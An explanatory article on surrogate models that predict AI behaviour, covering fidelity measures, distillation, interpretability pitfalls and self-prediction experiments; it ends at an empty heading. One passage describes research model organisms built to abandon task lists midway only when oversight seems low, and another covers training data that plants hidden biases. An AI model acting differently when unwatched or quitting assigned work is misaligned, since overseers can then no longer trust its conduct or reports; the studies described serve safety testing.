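# Predicting an AI model's behaviour with a surrogate model, and whether such prediction is understanding

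## What a surrogate model is and what it is asked to predict

A surrogate model is a model that people train or study to predict what another model, called the target, will do. In AI research the target is usually a language model. The surrogate can be almost anything that yields a guess about the target's behaviour, such as another language model, a small neural network, or a decision tree with three questions. *Latent Debate* (2025), a paper on interpreting language models, represents the target as a function $M$ from inputs to outputs and the usual kind of surrogate as a function $S$ with $S(x) \approx M(x)$ for an input $x$.

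A language model is a program that reads a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software then draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, so one training run can produce many checkpoints that behave differently. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes when turning an input into an output. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

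### The engineering origin

The word "surrogate" comes from engineering. Someone designing a wing can simulate the airflow over any proposed shape, but each simulation may take hours, and the search for a good shape may need thousands of them. So the engineer simulates a limited number of shapes spread across the range of possible designs, fits a quick-to-compute formula to the results, checks it against further simulations, and then uses it to search. Simpson, Booker and colleagues, in *Approximation Methods in Multidisciplinary Analysis and Optimization*, a record of a 2002 panel discussion, give the example of Ford, where one crash simulation of a full passenger car took between 36 and 160 hours. They explain that the approximation "acts as a surrogate for the original code". It is also called a metamodel, meaning a model of a model. Simpson and Korte tried two such approximations in designing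 a rocket nozzle: a simple polynomial and kriging, a more flexible method that typically passes exactly through every point in the sample.

One panellist showed three formulas, all fitted to the same sample of runs. An engineer could use any of them to draw a picture of the possible designs, but the pictures differed in accuracy. The panel therefore insisted on checking a surrogate before relying on it, and this warning also applies to AI.

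Language models make the problem harder in at least two ways. First, a prompt can be any text, while engineering problems tend to have few inputs. One jet-engine inlet that the panel discussed had 11 geometric parameters, and the panellists already worried that every extra variable requires more sample runs. Second, many engineering simulations return the same output for the same input, but a language model normally draws its words at random, so even a perfect surrogate will get some individual answers wrong.

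### Why not just run the target?

Sometimes the target model doesn't exist yet. A developer choosing training data would like to know how the data will affect the finished model, but reading the data may not help. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied training sets that look harmless but leave a model with a strong bias towards, say, pandas or Ronald Reagan. Neither human readers nor leading language models could reliably spot the problem in the data. The developer could instead train the model and then test it, but that takes time and money.

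In other cases the target exists, but it is a commercial model whose weights the company keeps private. Outside researchers can send it prompts but cannot inspect or alter its activations. Running the target can also be expensive, especially when many copies interact and each step of each copy needs a new call. Some tests are also dangerous, because an agent with access to live accounts or outside computers can cause the damage that testers fear while it is being tested.

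The last reason is that nobody can try every input, even on a model that is finished, open, cheap and safe to run. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are $10^{60}$ possible prompts of 20 words, and many of the worrying cases are far longer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, points out that short tests may miss how a model behaves when it has long-term goals, conflicting instructions, tools or a long series of earlier exchanges. A cheap surrogate lets a tester try more inputs, but still only a tiny fraction of them, so it is mostly useful for choosing which inputs to examine.

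### Four kinds of surrogate

A trained predictor learns from records of the target's behaviour. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated groups of 17 language-model agents placed on a circle. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the language model. To see whether a model that needs less computation could replace those calls, the researchers fitted one surrogate for each of the three formats in which the agents could read the positions. Each surrogate took a numerical description of the other agents' positions and returned probabilities for the three actions.

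All three surrogates passed their tests on artificial arrangements that the researchers had kept out of the training data. For two of them, the training data did not adequately cover the arrangements that arose in live runs, where the agents reacted to one another, and the researchers did not take those two further. The third predicted "stay" in some live arrangements where the language model moved. A revised version did better on average in a comparison with 44 new runs, though not on every measure.

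A sibling model is trained in a similar way to the target. It may be a smaller version, an earlier checkpoint, or a rerun of the same training with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want regulators to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish an "analog model" as well, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights, a closely matching design and the same training data and objectives. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, roughly a thousandth of the frontier model's training budget. Their paper is advocacy, and a sceptic would dispute its central premise that what researchers learn on the small model reliably carries over to the large one.

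A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study that fault. The name comes from biology, where scientists study mice and fruit flies partly to learn about other animals. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by a team at the AI company Anthropic, proposed "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that worry safety researchers most. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used more modest faults, fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-8B, into five organisms with one fault each. One does the first 25 to 60 per cent of a list of tasks and then stops. The faults appear only when the opening instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each organism has a control trained on the same user prompts, but with well-behaved answers.

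A model organism supports a conditional prediction about roughly what a target would look like if it had a particular fault, and whether a particular test would catch it. The formula $S(x) \approx M(x)$ fits this case badly, because nobody claims that an ordinary target abandons its task lists as the organism does.

A simple surrogate is one that a person can read. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a software tool for explaining models, shows the usual procedure in a few lines of code. A user trains a neural network, collects the labels it assigns, and fits a decision tree to those labels instead of the true ones. The tree in the example has a depth of three, so it classifies any input with at most three tests. Because the tree learns from the network's labels, it should also copy the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly rejects a loan applicant, a good surrogate rejects the same applicant.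 *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces the idea back to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks.

Surrogates that are easier to read tend to match the original model less closely. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports on surrogates for a neural network that grades essays. The closest match was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is much harder to read than a single tree. It still left between 5 and 19 per cent of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

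These labels overlap because they describe both how people obtain a surrogate and what they want from it. The *ReasonX* tree is a trained predictor that is also legible. The proposed analog models are siblings, but they are also partly trained predictors, because the plan includes training the small model to copy the large one's outputs (distillation).

### Three things that are easily confused with a surrogate

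Running the target model itself is not surrogate modelling, even on an isolated computer with invented data. Such a test gives direct evidence of how the target behaves on the inputs tried, though the result may not hold for other inputs or in real use. Testing a surrogate leaves the same uncertainty, and also leaves open whether the target would behave the same way even on the inputs tried.

Scaling curves predict only a model's test score. Researchers plot the scores of a series of models against their size or the computing power used to train them, draw a line through the points, and read off the score of a bigger model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite the smoothness of such curves as a reason to trust small models. But a curve can't be given a prompt, and two models with the same score may fail on entirely different questions. More elaborate forecasts of scores have the same limit. In *Language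 Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a language model used 244 records of experiments from four training set-ups to forecast the gains from 71 changes in a fifth. The records improved its ranking of the changes whichever set-up was the fifth, but it forecast only the size of each improvement, not what the improved model would write.

The third thing is a description of the target's internal mechanism, meaning which parts of the network respond to what and how they combine to produce an answer. A surrogate can match every output and still work quite differently inside. *Latent Debate* distinguishes conventional surrogates, which imitate only the target's input-output behaviour, from a middle case, "structured" surrogates, which must also approximate the target's intermediate states. Calling a surrogate structured is therefore a claim about mechanism, which has to be checked separately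 from the match in outputs.

### What gets predicted

The narrowest prediction concerns a single output, such as the label a classifier will assign or the option a language model will pick on a multiple-choice question. Because language models draw their words at random, it often makes more sense to predict a probability distribution over outputs, as with Ezaki and colleagues' three actions. Researchers can only estimate the true distribution by giving the target the same input many times, and the estimates vary. When Ezaki and colleagues gave a GPT model identical descriptions in two separate batches, the estimated probabilities differed by 0.092 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A surrogate's error of that size may therefore be due entirely to random variation in the estimates.

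Developers often care more about how often a model behaves a certain way across many uses than about any single answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies such rates, including how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. The best predictor there was simply the average rate of other models, which can be computed without asking the target model anything. This average correlated with the target's own rates at 0.37. The target's forecast of itself correlated at only 0.20, even after it had seen the exact test questions. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation between subjects, so both forecasts are weak, but the average is a useful baseline for judging other surrogates.

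A harder task is to predict the response to an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's input, activations or training made to see its effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers. It then showed each model a transcript whose prompt contained a hint, and asked whether the answer would change without the hint. Deleting the hint and running the model again shows whether the prediction was right. The trained models did substantially better than the untrained one. Here the predictor and the target are versions of one model, but an outside surrogate could be given the same task.

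Finally, one may want to predict a model's behaviour after further training, as Wang and colleagues did. Their surrogate for the future model is the present one with its activations adjusted and its weights unchanged. They feed it the candidate training examples, record its activations at the end of each, and take the average, $h$. Then, while the model answers a question such as what its favourite animal is, they add a multiple of $h$ to its activations $a$, so that $\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$, and count how often the suspected preference appears. On Qwen3-14B this took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 for the actual fine-tuning.

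The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the model named pandas 13.4 per cent of the time. The method predicted that this would rise to 25.8 per cent, and it rose to 30.0. For the United Kingdom, the method predicted 13.0 per cent and the actual rate was 11.2. For Ronald Reagan, it predicted a rise from 9.4 to 22.0 per cent, but the rate rose to 98.4. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83.0 per cent, but the rate fell to 3.4. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which value's prediction to trust.

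Someone who had seen only the panda result would have had no reason to expect the New York one. We largely need experiments to find out which targets and inputs such predictions hold for, and after which changes. Even if all four forecasts had been perfect, we would still have to ask whether a correct prediction shows or gives any understanding of the target. AI safety researchers argued about this in 2023, but the issue is much older than AI. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of astronomers who added circles upon circles to the paths of the planets and got excellent predictions with little idea of why the planets moved as they did. It also observes that for many people who work with data, "understanding" can only mean good prediction on cases the model has never seen.

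## How closely a surrogate matches its target

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's. The simplest way to measure it is to give both models the same inputs and count how often they return the same answer. For a target $M$ and a surrogate $S$, the agreement rate is

$$A_\mu(S, M) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[S(x) = M(x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the query distribution, meaning the range of inputs and how often each one occurs. An agreement rate means little without it. A surrogate for a bank's chatbot might agree with the chatbot on 99 per cent of questions about opening hours and 60 per cent of disputes over fraud, so the overall figure depends on how many of each the tester includes.

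When the models return probabilities, the agreement rate normally compares only the likeliest answer from each. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used this measure alongside the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the probability of every answer into account. If the target gives answer $j$ the probability $p_j$ and the surrogate gives it $q_j$, then for that input

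$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Its average over inputs drawn from $\mu$ is a single measure of how much the surrogate differs from its target.

Agreement and divergence can rank surrogates differently. If the target answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the surrogate with probability 0.6, they count as agreeing because "yes" is the likelier answer for both, but the divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, they count as disagreeing, yet the divergence is only 0.0008. The divergence is also asymmetric. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to something the target sometimes does, but stays finite if the surrogate only gives some probability to something the target never does.

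### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, and two accurate models need not be close copies of each other. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of a set of yes/no questions, they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer. If they are wrong on the same questions, they agree on 100 per cent of the set. If their errors never coincide, they disagree on 10 + 10 = 20 per cent and agree on 80 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82$ per cent. We should therefore expect 82 per cent agreement even from two models that have nothing in common except their 90 per cent accuracy.

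Stanton and colleagues give a similar warning, using the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55, 75 and 95 per cent of a test. The best model can agree with the worst on at most 60 per cent of inputs and must agree with the middle one on at least 70 per cent, but that doesn't make the middle one a better copy. To control for this in distillation, where researchers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher", they train a second student by the same procedure from a different teacher and check how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from having learned the task well, and there is no sign that it copied anything particular to its teacher.

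### Why high agreement says little about rare behaviour

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs independently from $\mu$ and the surrogate agrees with the target on every one. The true rate of disagreement, $r$, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreement in 10,000 trials is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $r$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

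$$(1-r)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

A bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows 300 disagreements in a million uses. It is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a disagreement. The bound also assumes that inputs in real use follow $\mu$, but a user trying to provoke bad behaviour won't choose inputs at random.

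Even a precise estimate of average agreement can hide the behaviour that matters. If a target does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a surrogate that never does it can still agree with the target 99.99 per cent of the time. A test on 10,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of the behaviour. KL divergence can hide it too. If the target's probability of the harmful act is 1 in 10,000 and the surrogate's is 1 in a million, the surrogate underestimates the probability by a factor of 100, but the divergence is only about 0.0004, half the value above for the trivial difference between 0.51 and 0.49.

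A tester who cares about a rare harmful act should measure the surrogate's fidelity on the cases where the target commits that act, by counting how many of them the surrogate predicted. Finding enough of these cases is hard because the act is rare, but researchers have tried using small models to estimate rare outcomes.

### Simple surrogates

People were fitting readable surrogates to neural networks long before language models. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to build decision trees by querying a trained network. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN isn't limited to examples that people have labelled. They reported that the trees were comprehensible, accurate and highly faithful to their networks. A tree could have any one of these properties without the others.

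A more recent approach fits one surrogate to a family of networks. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A formula called the kernel determines what the curves tend to look like, for instance how quickly they vary and whether they repeat. Li and colleagues collected predictions from networks that share a design but differ in their random starting weights, then adjusted the kernel to make those predictions as probable as possible. The fitted surrogate describes what networks of this design tend to do, so it won't necessarily reproduce a particular network's answer.

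In one demonstration, Li and colleagues fitted kernels to groups of 50 untrained networks. Curves sampled from the fitted process were periodic where the networks' curves were, and varied faster for networks with 32 layers than for those with 16. Other networks produced curves that rose to a sharp point and fell again. The surrogate captured the rise and fall but not the point, because the chosen kernel cannot produce one, however much data it is fitted to. The method also reproduced the known fact that networks trained on a sum of slow and fast waves learn the slow ones first. Kernels fitted later in training contained a wider range of frequencies.

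### Distilled copies

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a surrogate matches its target when both have the same architecture, so that a perfect copy is possible.

Copying a network worked in one experiment on an easy task. Researchers trained a small network (the teacher) on 200 images of handwritten digits, and it reached about 85 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second network of the same design (the student) to copy the teacher on up to several hundred thousand images. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99 per cent of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

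Stanton and colleagues then tried a 56-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Adding artificially generated images to the student's training set improved agreement only modestly, leaving it far below 99 per cent. With the smaller training sets, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher fully. The student's accuracy fell as it matched the teacher more closely. When they instead used the averaged predictions of three networks as the teacher, students that matched it more closely were also more accurate, but a large gap in agreement remained.

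Giving the student more capacity made very little difference. The problem also appeared with another network design, with a much larger image collection, and with film reviews in place of images. Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation as a key cause, because the student doesn't fully match the teacher even on the examples it trains on. Students trained on the teacher's training data were more accurate but less faithful than students trained on fresh data.

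These 2021 results show that a shared design doesn't guarantee that a student will match its teacher, and that the student's accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring its agreement with the teacher. The classifiers tested are tiny by current standards, and the results don't settle how well one language model can copy another. The findings matter for proposals such as that of Upadhyay and colleagues, whose small public analogs of frontier models would learn partly by distillation.

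### A close match that misses the task

A surrogate can also track its target closely and still be a poor guide to whatever the target is predicting. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fits a linear formula $g$ to the predictions of a neural network $f$ and measures fidelity by the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula accounts for:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

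A $\lambda$ of 1 means that the network behaves exactly like a linear formula. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve $x \sin x$ between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and captures none of its variation. The network learned the curve almost perfectly, and as expected, $\lambda$ was close to zero, at −0.01.

For medical insurance costs, the table gives the share of variation that each model accounted for, first in the network's predictions and then in the actual costs.

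| Model | Network's predictions | Actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the actual costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate matches the network well (0.92) but predicts the actual insurance costs worse (0.67) than an ordinary linear formula does. Eshbaugh explains that the surrogate misses the part of the network's behaviour that gives the network its advantage. The lower figure is not a defect for someone who only wants to know what the network will output, because the 0.92 measures that. But it would be a mistake to read the surrogate's formula as an account of what drives insurance costs.

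The size of the gap is somewhat suspicious, though. If the surrogate were the best linear copy, and all these scores came from the same large population, least squares would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. It would be strange for a reasonably trained network to leave room for such an easy improvement, so part of the gap probably comes from small samples or from the way Eshbaugh fitted the models. The general point still holds, because copying a model and predicting the world are different objectives.

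### Agreement on new kinds of input

All the measures so far take $\mu$ as given, but a stricter test changes it. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and then tested both models on the poorest and richest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range but fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth, a drop that could not have been predicted from the middle-range figure.

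In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error in predicting prices rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate had predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range, but it predicted them slightly better here. Stable fidelity therefore does not show that the target is still accurate.

How testers split their data determines how new the test inputs are to the surrogate. Ezaki and colleagues, whose agents on a circle choose to advance, stay or move back, measured the language model's response to each artificial arrangement of agents in two separate batches. If one batch is used to train the surrogate and the other to test it, every test arrangement also appears in the training data, and the test shows only whether the responses are repeatable. They therefore ran four further tests that kept both measurements of an arrangement together, either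 in the training data or in the test data. One of these tests held back entire families of arrangements. However, they chose between types of surrogate mainly by the repeatability test, which is the easiest.

For a language model, the wording of the prompt is also part of the input. Ezaki and colleagues gave a GPT model the same six numbers with and without irrelevant extra text. The extra text shifted the model's action probabilities by 0.41 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale of difference, while repeating the same prompt shifted them by only 0.07. Their surrogates receive only the numbers, so they cannot predict such shifts, and each one approximates a particular model given a particular prompt format.

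### Replacing the target in a running system

This problem is harder when the surrogate stands in for an agent, because the surrogate's actions help determine its next inputs. A small error can fade, or it can lead the whole group into arrangements that the real agents would never have produced. The study by Ezaki and colleagues is useful here because they report each stage of testing, including the failures.

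They fitted the surrogates as follows. For each arrangement $\rho_i$ of the other agents, they called the language model $n_i$ times and counted how often it chose each action, giving counts $c_{i,f}$ for action $f$. They described the arrangement by 15 numbers, such as how evenly the other agents split into two opposite groups. For the two surrogates whose target read a histogram, they added the histogram's 24 values. They then chose the surrogate's probabilities $q_f$ to minimise

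$$\ell = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_f c_{i,f} \ln q_f(\rho_i)}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

This is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence from the measured probabilities to the surrogate's, since the two quantities differ only by an amount that does not depend on the surrogate. The histogram surrogates also had to beat a baseline that used the number of other agents but not their positions.

Before using any surrogate in a simulation, Ezaki and colleagues checked whether its training data covered the arrangements that arise when language-model agents interact. The training data had to contain similar arrangements, and the language model had to have responded to them consistently. One histogram surrogate failed because the language model tended to stay still in the live arrangements but had moved in the most similar training arrangements. The other had an exact match in its training data for every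 live arrangement, so a check on distance alone would have passed it. It failed because, in 64 per cent of the main set of cases, the language model's responses to the nearest training arrangements disagreed too much to support a prediction. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was random noise, a missing descriptor or a change in the commercial model over time.

The remaining surrogate imitated a GPT model that read a six-number summary of the other agents' positions. Tests on artificial arrangements showed no obvious problem. The researchers then froze arrangements from live runs and showed them to the language model again, a procedure they call replay. In one set of 30, the language model never chose to stay, while the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 0.13. If that error held throughout a run, an agent that should move at all 100 steps would stand still at about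 13 of them.

The language model mostly stays still when the other agents form two equal and opposite groups, but an imbalance of 2 per cent, the smallest the researchers tried, is enough to make it move. The surrogate learned the first pattern but wrongly extended it to unequal groups. It made each prediction from up to 32 similar training cases, which probably blurred this sharp boundary.

The revised version uses one predictor for nearly symmetric arrangements and another, which relies on only the six most similar cases, for everything else. On the 30 replayed arrangements, the revised version's average probability of staying dropped to 0.03. The researchers then froze the revised version and compared it and the original, unchanged since before the replay, with 44 new runs of the real language model. These runs took 55,600 calls in all and used groups of 9 or 17 agents and new settings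 for how far each action moves an agent.

| Quantity predicted for each run | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents move | 0.057 | 0.035 to 0.080 |
| Probability of staying | 0.061 | 0.037 to 0.084 |
| Final alignment of the group (0 to 1) | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.023 |

The revision improved all three averages, although in some settings the old version came closer. The first two rows measure nearly the same thing, since an agent that doesn't move has stayed. Final alignment, the outcome the study is about, improved slightly. These figures compare the new surrogate with the old one, so they don't show that it is good enough to replace the language model, and Ezaki and colleagues don't claim that it is. They repaired one known error, which they found only by going back to states from the running system.

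### Agreement under intervention, and rival surrogates that fit equally well

Another strict test is to change something inside the target and see whether the surrogate predicts the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A system receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either part is 1. In normal operation, $Y$ always equals $X$.

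Suppose we build three surrogates for this system, one with only part $A$, one with only part $B$, and one with both. All three predict the output correctly on every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. If we force $A$ to be 1 regardless of the input, the real system always outputs 1. The surrogate with only $B$ cannot represent this change and still predicts $Y = X$, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 makes the surrogate with only $A$ fail in the same way. Only the surrogate with both parts predicts the output correctly under both changes.

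The paper builds a general account on this idea. It treats every explanation of a neural network as a surrogate whose job is to answer causal queries about the network. A query $q$ might ask what the network outputs on some input, or what it would output if someone forced an internal activation to a given value. Anyone offering an explanation has to make three choices: a distribution $\mu$ over queries, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates (decision trees, say, or subsets of the network's parts), and a measure $D$ of how far a predicted answer is from the true one. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the system $\mathfrak{C}$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from surrogate $e$, then the error to minimise is

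$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which every query has the form "what is the output on this input?". If $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the error is one minus the agreement rate. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the error is the average divergence. If even the best surrogate in $\mathcal{E}$ has a large error, $\mathcal{E}$ is too restrictive, as when it contains only straight lines and the target is $x \sin x$.

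Several incompatible surrogates may tie for the smallest error. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable and argues that this is true of the most common tasks in interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. Preferring the simplest surrogate doesn't always help. In the example, it rules out the correct surrogate, which has both parts, and leaves $A$ alone tied with $B$ alone. No preference that treats the two parts alike can break that tie. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, but extra kinds of query can. Where some surrogate answers everything perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect surrogates but never enlarge it. While several surrogates still tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. In the example, this would mean reporting that either part is enough to produce the behaviour and that the evidence doesn't favour one over the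 other.

The tie matters in practice because a developer who retrains the system might accidentally alter part $A$, and the three surrogates would then give different forecasts despite their perfect records. The tie also bears on whether a surrogate that predicts well gives any understanding of its target.

The paper argues that many of the fixes for these problems so far have been statistical ones under other names, such as comparison with a random baseline. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will fix the problems one at a time. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond to social emotions, because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar result in language models. A simple classifier that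 reads the activations of BERT, an older language model, can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers repeated this with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised, the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. So a surrogate that predicts better than chance may not have picked up anything the target learned.

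People who think a network implements one particular algorithm raise a different objection, that accepting many surrogates seems defeatist. The paper replies that they need identifiability more than anyone, because without it the evidence cannot single out that algorithm. That seems right, but identifiability is hard to achieve in practice. In the example, we knew that the system had two parts and which interventions would tell them apart. In a large network, the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and the paper leaves open how to find the interventions that would reveal them.

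## Training one language model to predict another

A surrogate for a language model can be another language model that has learned from examples of what the target does. Researchers call this cross-prediction. The surrogate can read the same prompts as the target, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of a prompt matter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the target many prompts and record its answers.
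2. Turn each answer into a question about what the target would do. If the target completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the question might be "What would the second character of the response be?", and the correct answer is "u".
3. Fine-tune a second model on these questions and answers.
4. Test it on questions about prompts that were not in its training data.

The predicting model's score is hard to interpret without a control, so researchers also train the target to predict itself, using the same examples of its behaviour. If the target still predicts itself better than the other model does, it may have privileged access, meaning that it can use information about itself that the other model cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour.

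If targets have privileged access, an outside surrogate will predict their behaviour less well than they can themselves, however many records it trains on, and a developer might do better to ask the target. If they don't, an outside model can predict just as well, and the developer doesn't have to rely on the target's account of itself, which may be dishonest.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. The prompts called for short answers, such as the next animal in a sequence, the end of a sentence from Wikipedia, or a choice between raising prices and treating customers fairly. The researchers asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it was the more wealth-seeking option. If they had asked for the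 whole answer, a model could have ignored the words "suppose you were asked" and responded to the prompt.

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts, and the test used six other sets. The properties were the same in both, so the test covered new kinds of prompt but not new kinds of question. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

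| Target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The comparison has to run in both directions because GPT-4o would have won both times if it had merely been the better predictor. GPT-4 showed a similar advantage in predicting itself, while GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

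Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations for the targets' advantage in predicting themselves. The outside model might have needed more examples, but GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000. Self-prediction training also changes the target's behaviour slightly, so they trained the outside model on the answers the target gave after this training, which should have helped the outside model. Finally, training might have made the targets easier to predict, but the advantage remained when the researchers resampled the test prompts to make the answers about as varied as before.

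The researchers also tested whether the models could predict probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. An accurate predictor would give "a" a 70 per cent chance of being the second character. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they didn't directly show how likely the alternatives were. On the animal prompts, predictions differed from Llama's actual probabilities by an average of 23.0 percentage points for Llama without training, 21.3 for the outside model trained on Llama's behaviour, and 8.7 for Llama trained on its own behaviour. Llama's advantage was less clear for some other properties, including whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option.

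In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the target's behaviour. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself, using 1,000 prompts with answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the prompts asked what the model would do. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, it should have kept predicting the old answers. Binder and colleagues call this evidence indirect. A stricter test would be to give an outside model the same 1,000 answers and check whether its predictions also shifted.

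### Computing the answer and reading off a property

Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism. A model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would first compute "Fuji" internally, as if responding to the prompt, and then find the "u". This would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, because the simulation would run on the changed weights. It would also explain the probabilities, since a model that computes "cat", "bear" and "bat" has the alternatives available even if its training examples never mentioned them. But this is still a hypothesis, because the experiments measured only the models' outputs.

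Self-simulation should fail when the answer is too long for the model to compute internally before it writes its first word. As expected, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be favourable.

The models also had no advantage over outside predictors in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5 per cent. Both were well above the 50 per cent baseline. Perhaps whether a model abandons its answer depends mostly on things an outsider can also judge, such as how hard the question is. This limit matters more for safety than the models' success in predicting the second character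 of a response, because a developer would want to know whether a model gives in to pressure. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which self-prediction succeeded have no practical use, because anyone can run the model on the prompt and look at the answer.

Self-simulation also suggests how a similar model could succeed. Let $M(x)$ be the target's answer to a prompt, $S(x)$ the surrogate's own answer, and $f$ the property in question. Suppose the surrogate computes its own answer and reads off the property correctly. Its prediction is right whenever the two answers share the property, which includes every case where they are identical, so

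$$\Pr\big[f(S(x)) = f(M(x))\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[S(x) = M(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the agreement rate, the simplest measure of fidelity. A rerun of the target that gives the same answer to 95 per cent of prompts could therefore predict the target with at least 95 per cent accuracy, without any records of its behaviour. On this account, the target's only advantage in predicting itself is that its answers always match its own, so a closely related model should do nearly as well.

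### Is it likeness or access to oneself?

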